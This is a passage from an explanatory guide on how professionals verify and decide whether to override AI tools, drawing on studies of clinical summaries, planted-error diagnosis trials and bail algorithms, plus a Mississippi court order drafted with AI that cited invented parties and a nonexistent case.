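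A doctor rated one summary likely to cause moderate harm, the most serious rating in the pilot. It recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Another doctor could have read this as an infection still under treatment. A link from the statement would have led to a note confirming the change of antibiotics, but the doctor would have had to read further to learn the reason. Independent reviewers later decided that this summary posed no risk, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026).

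Some of the omissions are easy to check for. Many of the missing facts came from events after the tool produced its overnight draft, so a doctor can find them by reading only the entries made since then. Others were laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes, which a doctor can find by opening the results page. The omissions that take the most work to find were details in the notes that the model had not identified as important.

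A line at the top of the summary stating when it was drafted and which types of record it covers might expose omissions better than a link on every sentence. Software could also use the links to list the notes that the summary never cites. Readers could check those notes first, though the list would not show facts that the summary omitted from notes it does cite.

A checklist of the facts that the decision depends on can help with the rest, though it can't reveal a fact that nobody thought to include. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built one into the software, using disease-specific "summary bundles" to guide a model towards the information that matters for patients admitted with heart failure.

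### Reviewing the notes of a meeting

Social workers often use AI to transcribe and summarise conversations, so the record to check against is the conversation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, spoke to social workers and to staff who buy and evaluate these tools in 17 local authorities. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking the output and others hours. Nobody had established how much review was enough.

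The workers caught serious errors, including garbled names and false reports of suicidal thoughts, but the research does not show how many they missed. Parker adds that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder to spot than a false statement, which fits Rickman's findings on summaries of care records.

A worker who was at the meeting has an advantage over the NYU residents, who had never met the patients. The worker may notice, without reading anything else, that the summary leaves out a threat or a disclosure. This works only while they remember the conversation, so it is better for that worker to review the notes the same day than for a manager to review them a week later.

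Some evidence suggests that this kind of review can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words may be easier to notice than a plausible sentence that a language model has invented. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

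Doctors also vary widely in how often they correct AI notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI note-taking tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The doctors reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history, so those notes are worth reading more slowly.

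Parker argues that employers should leave social workers enough of the time they save to do this checking, rather than giving them more cases. Parker accepts that an imperfect AI note may be as good as one written by an overstretched social worker. But if managers assume that all the saved time can go to extra visits, workers will probably check less.

### When to stop

People can misjudge how much time they have for checking. The Stanford doctors thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the computer logs showed a saving of at most three minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. That relief may be valuable in itself. The doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a 0 to 4 scale, although only 11 doctors took part and there was no control group.

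A worked example shows what is at stake. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a team uses 100 AI summaries, each of which saves 15 minutes of writing. Together they contain 50 serious faults, of which 20 are false statements and 30 are omissions. For each type of fault,

faults that pass = number of faults × (1 − share caught),

and for the team as a whole,

net minutes saved = minutes saved in writing − minutes spent checking.

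| Method | Minutes per summary | False statements caught | Omissions caught | Faults that pass | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50 | 25 hours |
| Follow links for key statements | 4 | 80% | 10% | 31 | 18 hours 20 minutes |
| Also read new entries and results, and use a checklist | 9 | 80% | 50% | 19 | 10 hours |
| Read the whole record | 20 | 95% | 80% | 7 | 8 hours 20 minutes lost |

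Following the links catches 19 faults in 400 minutes, or about 21 minutes per fault. Adding the newest entries, the results and a checklist catches another 12, at about 42 minutes each. Reading everything catches 12 more, at about 92 minutes each, but the team would have been quicker writing the summaries itself.

The result depends heavily on how much time the tool saves. If each summary saved only five minutes of writing, a team that followed the links would still save one minute overall, but any more thorough check would take more time than the tool saved. A team that doesn't know its own fault rate can't do this calculation properly, which is one reason for an organisation to sample the output.

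Reading the whole record may well still be worth it when the decision is whether to detain someone or remove a child, even if it takes 92 minutes to find one more serious fault. That time would be hard to justify for a routine appointment letter. Guidance for judges in England and Wales requires them to read the underlying documents in every case.

In other work, a reader can reasonably stop checking once they have confirmed in the record every fact the decision depends on and looked at any information the tool had no access to. Errors in AI summaries probably cluster, so a reader who finds a serious one, such as an invented allergy, should correct it and then either check the rest of the summary much more closely or put it aside and work from the record.

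## Following or overriding the tool

Once professionals have checked the output, they still have to decide whether to do what it recommends. There are four possible outcomes. In a bail case, for example:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge follows | A good decision, such as releasing someone who returns to court | The tool's error becomes the judge's, such as releasing someone who disappears |
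| Judge overrides | The judge adds an error, such as detaining someone who would have returned | The judge corrects the error, such as detaining someone who would have disappeared |

With more than two choices, as in diagnosis, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen ear specialists and trainees at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 images on their own. Three months later they diagnosed the same images with a model's diagnosis beside each one. In 499 of the 1,300 initial assessments, the doctor's diagnosis differed from the model's.

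| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepted the model's diagnosis | 379 | 16 |
| Doctor rejected it | 55 to 71 | 33 to 49 |

The lower row has ranges because doctors who rejected the model's diagnosis were right 33 times and wrong 71 times, and the model may also have been wrong in some of those 71. The model misdiagnosed five of the 100 images, which makes 65 assessments across 13 doctors. Doctors accepted the model's error or corrected it in 49 of these, so the doctor and the model were both wrong in at most 16.

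The doctors could tell good advice from bad. They rejected at least 67% of the model's wrong diagnoses and at most 16% of its right ones. Yet only 32% of their rejections led to the right diagnosis, because the model was rarely wrong. The same arithmetic makes most sepsis alerts false when few patients have sepsis.

### Why the override rate says so little

Suppose two caseworkers each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a tool that is right 80% of the time. Each overrides it 20 times.

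| | Errors corrected | Errors added | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 16 | 4 | 92 |
| Caseworker B | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Someone who always follows | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The last column comes from

right decisions = tool's right answers + errors corrected − errors added.

Both caseworkers override the tool in 20% of cases, but A improves on its results and B worsens them. B's results are what one would expect from overriding a random fifth of cases. In yes-or-no decisions, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct an error. A lower share may still be acceptable if the overrides correct much more serious errors than they add.

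The recorded rate may also be wrong. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. Officers there run the risk assessment before the judge sees it, and can override its recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Many workers told Riley they also intervened informally in ways they understood would change the tool's inputs or outputs.

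Some inputs leave officers plenty of room for interpretation. Virginia's tool includes whether the defendant is employed, defined as working at least 20 hours a week or being someone's main carer. One officer cared whether a job gave structure to the person's time and didn't mind whether they paid tax on it. If an officer counts a doubtful job as employment and this changes the recommendation, the records will still show that everyone followed the tool.

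### Following wrong advice

Researchers can test whether doctors notice bad advice by planting errors in it. Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

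Half of the physicians could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

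Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with planted errors was about 23 points.

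### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors make diagnoses, objected that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor might do just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's note. If so, the trial is evidence that bad advice misleads doctors, but not that doctors trust machines too much.

According to the AEA RCT Registry's entry for *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups in the trial used GPT-4o. Neither group received the same errors from a person, so the trial can't rule out that participants would have responded to those errors in the same way.

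There was also no group without AI, which makes the size of the harm uncertain. The gap between the groups has two parts:

right advice − wrong advice = (right advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice).

The gap is the sum of the points gained from good advice and the points lost to bad advice. A gap of 14 points could be a gain of ten and a loss of four, in which case bad advice did much less harm than it seemed to.

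Other studies compare doctors who received wrong advice with doctors who received none. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions and then saw advice that the researchers had invented and presented as AI output. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points from the doctors' first answers, while their confidence rose by nearly six points.

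In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only 140, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not.

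So doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. Without the hidden suggestions, one might have blamed the AI for all 29 matches. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped somewhat, as doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it, although they couldn't look anything up in either case. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

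On this evidence, wrong AI advice probably makes doctors perform worse than they would alone, but none of these studies has shown that it is worse than wrong advice from a person. The distinction hardly matters to a patient, but it matters more to a hospital choosing a remedy, because a general warning about AI will help only if doctors trust AI too much in general. If doctors believe plausible advice from any source, they need a way to tell which advice is wrong.

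### A warning beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a traffic-light signal for each one and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests.

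According to a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour came from three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The colour was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%.

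The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real but could be small. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The traffic light may have worked as a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, because it showed doctors which recommendations other models had rated as doubtful. A hospital could build the same check, which makes the result more useful in one way. But models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a usable tool should produce. When errors are rare, a larger share of the red lights will be false alarms, and doctors may start to ignore them.

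### When the outcomes contradict the tool

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether professionals learn from experience when a tool is wrong, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

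The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates:

effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it.

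| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat and still believed in them after seeing 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked. The researchers measured attitudes to AI in the first experiment, and physicians who were keener on it were not significantly more likely to follow the labels.

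Following a label can prevent people from collecting the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group would do without the drug. Chance is unlikely to explain why the average ratings clearly favoured the labels. In a sample of only 60 patients, some physicians will have happened to see recoveries that seemed to support the labels, but about as many should have seen recoveries that seemed to contradict them.

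It may have been reasonable to defer to the AI about an unfamiliar disease, especially since nobody said whether the system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that real doctors have much more information about a patient. In 2025 they had found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not describe as coming from an AI. That supports the objection that people will follow wrong information whatever its source.

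### Does experience help?

The best-known early evidence on the effect of experience comes from a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, but misled the least experienced most.

Experience can also make people reject good advice. In the Korean study, professors adopted the model's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. Without AI, the professors were the most accurate group, at 79%. With AI they reached 90%, while the senior trainees rose from 65% to 94%. The model alone scored 95%.

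The study had only three professors, so this may reflect those individuals more than their experience. Yi and colleagues also excluded any image on which two experts disagreed. The model might do worse on those images. If so, a professor's readiness to reject its advice would be more useful in an ordinary clinic than in the study.

### Bail judges who override

The quality of overrides in court is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) works around this problem using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

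The city's algorithm scored the risk of a missed hearing and of a new arrest. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends isn't necessarily worse at predicting risk. The judge may simply accept more risk in return for fewer detentions. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

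effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct among those the judge released − misconduct among those the algorithm would have released.

Misconduct means missing a hearing or being rearrested, and both terms are shares of the people released. If a judge released 80% of defendants, those defendants are compared with the 80% who had the lowest scores. A positive result means the judge chose less accurately than the algorithm.

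The second term includes people the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. Judges worked rotating shifts, so each received a nearly random set of cases. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group of defendants would behave. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different cut-offs to build the comparison for each judge.

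In this study, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed a hearing or were rearrested. The researchers also estimate that if the judges had released everyone, the figure would have been 14.7%. This implies that the people the judges detained were, on average, less risky than the people they released, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

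The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. They ran these checks because the judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violence above all. In the weighted version, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In separate groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, the share was always at least 74%.

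The finding may not hold in other courts. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and rarely included a prosecutor. A judge who hears proper argument might learn more that would improve the decision. The estimated share of judges who beat the algorithm is also imprecise. Its standard error is six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or about a fifth.

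### What the better judges did differently

The researchers could not grade individual judges reliably, so they compared those who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with everyone else, the "high-skill" group. Some of the high-skill judges may also have been worse than the algorithm. But a judge's performance in the first half of their cases helped to predict their performance in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

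High-skill judges overrode about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict skill. Law enforcement experience was the only background factor that did, and judges who had it were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The two groups also used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference probably lay in how they used other information. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of misconduct. They were more willing to release people when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to someone's safety, although these factors did predict misconduct.

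Low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate in unrelated cases was about 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate barely changed.

Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about what mattered when they set money bail. High-skill judges gave more weight to the defendant's mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and ability to pay, while low-skill judges gave more weight to race. High-skill judges set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or addiction treatment, or to forbid contact with a victim.

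Part of these judges' advantage may therefore have come from setting better conditions of release, not only from better predictions. If a judge sends a defendant to treatment, the defendant might attend a hearing that they would otherwise have missed, as the algorithm predicted. The researchers themselves call their evidence on what set these judges apart suggestive.

### What closer adherence might do

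If most judges' overrides make decisions worse, courts might want judges to follow the tool more often. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of doing so in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They found that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

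Judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, but reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to each group. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller when judges followed the tool more. The researchers conclude that courts could release more people and reduce disparities, with no effect on public safety, if the judges who seldom followed the tool did so more often.

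This assumes that a judge pushed to follow the tool would get the same results as one who follows it by choice. The assumption is hard to check because the researchers could not explain half of the variation between judges by anything they could observe. Randomised trials, such as the one in Dane County, can test more directly how a tool changes what judges do.

The RAND result is compatible with the finding that a judge's override rate is unrelated to skill, because the two studies measure different things. Judges who often override recommendations to release will detain more people. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

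Judges who overrode the tool often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than it did. These tools usually include criminal history already, so these judges may have been counting it twice.

### When caseworkers improve on the score

Riley's review of earlier research notes that caseworkers' overrides in child welfare may have made decisions more accurate and reduced racial disparities. But Riley also cites evidence that judges' overrides in court more often favour white defendants and penalise Black and Latino ones.

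One possible explanation is that the caseworker has better information. A score computed from government records reflects a family's past contact with public agencies. A caseworker may also know what a teacher has just reported, whether the alleged abuser still lives with the child, and whether an old file concerns someone else. Some families may also score higher only because they have had more contact with agencies, and a caseworker who recognises this can correct for it.

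That explanation fits the bail study but doesn't establish that caseworkers generally do better than their tools. Caseworkers can misuse extra information, just as judges do. Still, the contrast suggests that an override rule that suits a bail court with five-minute hearings may be wrong for a child welfare office.

### Good reasons to override

The best reason to override the tool is that you have relevant information it lacks. In the Korean study, the doctors looked at the same still images as the model, so they could beat it only by reading an image better. In a clinic, they would also have the patient's symptoms and history.

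The information has to be both new to the tool and related to the outcome. The bail study includes examples of each condition failing.

| What the judge knows | Did the algorithm already use it? | Does it help to predict misconduct? | Reason to override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant is on probation | Yes | Yes | No, unless the tool underweights it |
| The defendant lives out of state | No | Not much | No |
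| Another defendant committed a violent crime last week | No | No | No |
| An officer reports a threat to a victim | No | Yes | Yes, for stricter conditions or detention |

The closer a case is to the cut-off, the less new information it takes to justify an override. For a new fact,

new odds = old odds × (how common the fact is among people who miss court / how common it is among people who attend).

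Suppose a court treats a 30% risk of missing a hearing as high, and a defendant scores 35%. The defendant's odds of missing the hearing are 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54, and the odds at the cut-off are about 0.43. A fact about the defendant would lower the risk to the cut-off if it were about 1.3 times as common among people who attend as among people who miss court. If the defendant scored 70%, the odds would be 2.33, and the fact would have to be more than five times as common among people who attend. A steady job might justify overriding the 35% score, but probably not the 70% score.

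Judges rarely have such figures and will have to estimate them, but doing the calculation can still stop them from letting a weak fact outweigh a very high or very low score.

An override is also justified when the tool has used a wrong fact, such as another person's conviction, or when the person being assessed is outside the population the tool was designed for. If a fact is wrong, the professional should correct it and rerun the tool if possible, because the new score may make an override unnecessary. Overriding a language model's written advice is likewise justified when the record contradicts a statement in it. The physicians in the planted-error trial had the case in front of them and could have compared each step of the AI's reasoning with it.

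Sometimes the professional accepts the prediction but not the recommendation. A judge may agree that a defendant has a 35% chance of missing court and still think that detention is too harsh for a minor charge, or that the law doesn't allow it. This is a disagreement about policy, so if a judge overrides the tool for the same reason in every similar case, the court should probably reconsider the cut-off for recommending detention.

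Fear of blame is a poor reason to override or follow a tool. It could lead a judge to detain a low-risk defendant after a shocking crime by someone else. It could also lead a judge to follow a doubtful recommendation. Albright suggests that judges follow recommendations partly because doing so protects them from blame if something goes wrong.

Knowing that the tool is sometimes wrong isn't enough reason to override it either. A tool that errs in 20% of cases is still right in 80%, and overriding it just because it can err produces Caseworker B's results. An experienced nurse who feels that a patient with a low score looks unwell has better grounds for doubt, because the unease may come from something real, such as a change in colour or speech. The nurse should examine the patient again before accepting the score.

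## Recording reasons and answering for the decision

A professional who follows or overrides a tool may have to explain the decision months later to a patient, an appeal court or a regulator. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, the case file will have new entries, and people will know the outcome. A record made at the time is the best evidence of what the tool produced, what the professional checked and why they made the decision.

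### What the record should hold

The record should include the output exactly as the professional saw it, because a language model may write a different summary if it is run again. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, which covers AI tools that examine tissue samples, recommends recording a stable model version with each output. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* recommends also recording the output's main limitations and how the clinician interpreted it.

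In this invented example, a doctor decides not to give antibiotics after a sepsis alert.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool, version and threshold | Sepsis model, version 2, alert at 30 |
| Output and time | Score of 34, alert at 14:10 |
| Information the tool had | Observations and blood results up to 13:55, no X-ray |
| The doctor's view before the alert, if any | Seen at 13:30, recovering from surgery, no sign of infection |
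| What the doctor checked | Examined the patient again at 14:20, read the surgeon's note and the new X-ray |
| Decision and reason | No antibiotics. The fast pulse fits the first day after this operation, and the X-ray is clear. |
| What would change the decision | Fever or falling blood pressure. Nurse to repeat observations in an hour. |

Software can fill in the first three rows, so the doctor only has to write the rest. The reason should include a fact that someone else could look up. "AI output reviewed" or "clinical judgement" could apply to any patient, so neither explains the decision.

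Many organisations ask for reasons only when someone departs from the tool. Kentucky's judges and Virginia's pretrial officers had to give a reason for an override. At a Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*, the software logs every override, and doctors must record why they modified the AI's diagnosis but not why they accepted it unchanged. Such rules make following the tool quicker and leave no evidence of whether the person who followed it thought about the case.

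*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, endorses a better rule from an article by Sokol, that clinicians should have their own reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, and should write it down. The fact that the system recommended something is not a sufficient reason to accept it. Doing this for every routine alert would take too long, so an organisation could require it for serious decisions and a random sample of the others.

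The log should also show who changed the tool's inputs. Riley found that pretrial workers sometimes adjusted inputs informally, which a log of overrides alone would not record.

### A court order with invented parties

*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* began when teachers, students, parents and campaign groups sued to block a Mississippi law of April 2025 that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge, issued a temporary restraining order, which stopped the state from enforcing the law while the court considered the case.

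Much of what the order said about the case was false. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, it contained

- eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case,
- two officials as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles,
- four phrases supposedly quoted from the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it,
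- declarations from four people who were not in the record, and
- a claim, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.

Anyone who compared the order with the complaint and the text of the law would have found most of this quickly. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named the Mississippi Library Association and a student group at Jackson State University among the plaintiffs. Both are plausible plaintiffs for such a case, which may be why nobody in the judge's office noticed.

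The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court then replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version still dated 20 July. The state asked Judge Wingate to restore the original alongside it, arguing that the appeal court would need a complete record, according to News From The States. He refused on 1 August. He called the errors clerical and wrote that "No further explanation is warranted", as quoted in ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*.

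The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* as a 1974 appeal decision, but no such case exists. Mississippi Today, a news site, had already reported that it could not find the case. Later in August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction that blocked parts of the law for longer and incorporated the corrected order by reference.

Wingate explained what had happened only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about AI. In a letter of 21 October 2025, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. He said the court had then issued an early draft by mistake, before his office's usual review and citation checks. He called this "a lapse in human oversight" and said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure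 to confirm facts, not an error in legal reasoning.

The judge also said that a second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and that staff now print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would have caught *Cousins*, because the case does not exist, but not the invented plaintiffs. To catch those, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the complaint.

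The state appealed against the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Mississippi. At the hearing on 31 August 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether anyone could be confident that the made-up names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026).

On 22 October 2026 the court vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. In his opinion, Smith called the proceedings "a botch job" and found that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings", according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

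The opinion cited legal errors as well as the invented material. It found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent and got the law on injunctions backwards, so the plaintiffs might have lost the injunction even if no one had used AI. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case, so the harsher language comes from the other two.

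The missing explanation counted against Wingate too. PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a column hostile to him, quotes the appeal judges' complaint that he never said why he had included "such apparently irrelevant material" or why the order was justified without it. A note of his own reasons, written before the clerk produced a draft, might have answered that. The judges wrote that they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have the original order, which they could read only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

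The plaintiffs lost the injunction and must start again before a new judge because of mistakes they had not made. The blocked parts of the law can take effect seven days after the deadline for seeking a rehearing passes or the court refuses one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

Wingate told Grassley's committee that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, but Wingate himself had signed the order. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that "the judge is responsible for the final opinion". That seems right here, because Wingate had the authority, the documents and the staff to check the draft.

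### Blame without control

Many people who answer for an automated system have much less control than that. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to a failed system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and those who designed and run it.

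One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running.

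Headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that they did so because the plant gave them wrong information. The designers and managers contributed to the accident at least as much but received less of the blame.

A caseworker who has 20 minutes for a file and receives only an AI summary of the interview is in a similar position to the operators. If the summary leaves out an arrest, the caseworker signs a bad refusal, and the form will show that a human made the decision. Whether the caseworker is a crumple zone depends on whether they had the source record, the time to read it and the authority to disagree. An investigator can establish this only if the organisation keeps records of workloads and access as well as of individual decisions.

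Surveys suggest that the blame would fall mainly on the professional. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that let respondents name more than one party, 77.4% held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. Doctors interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* agreed that responsibility stays with them, but noted that they do not control how the tools are designed or how they work.

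### Radiologists before mock jurors

Few negligence cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers study blame by asking members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein and colleagues showed more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist had missed something and the patient's side sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the first case, a missed bleed in the brain.

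| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong, or 1 minus the negative predictive value.

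The radiologist made the same mistake in all four versions, but participants blamed them most when the AI had been right. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is always right, and that learning otherwise gives them more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. This doesn't fully explain the drop from 50% to a third, because that radiologist had agreed with the AI. A low error rate may instead have made trusting the all-clear seem reasonable.

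In a second experiment by the same group, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the warning.

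The second radiologist followed the "own view first" arrangement and still missed the bleed, so participants seem to have given credit for visible care. That is a reason to record the time of the first reading, since a jury can't give credit for a reading that nobody can prove. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of reading before the AI. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the extra reading takes time, so a department would have to weigh that against the lower legal risk.

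### The bind for a clinician who overrides

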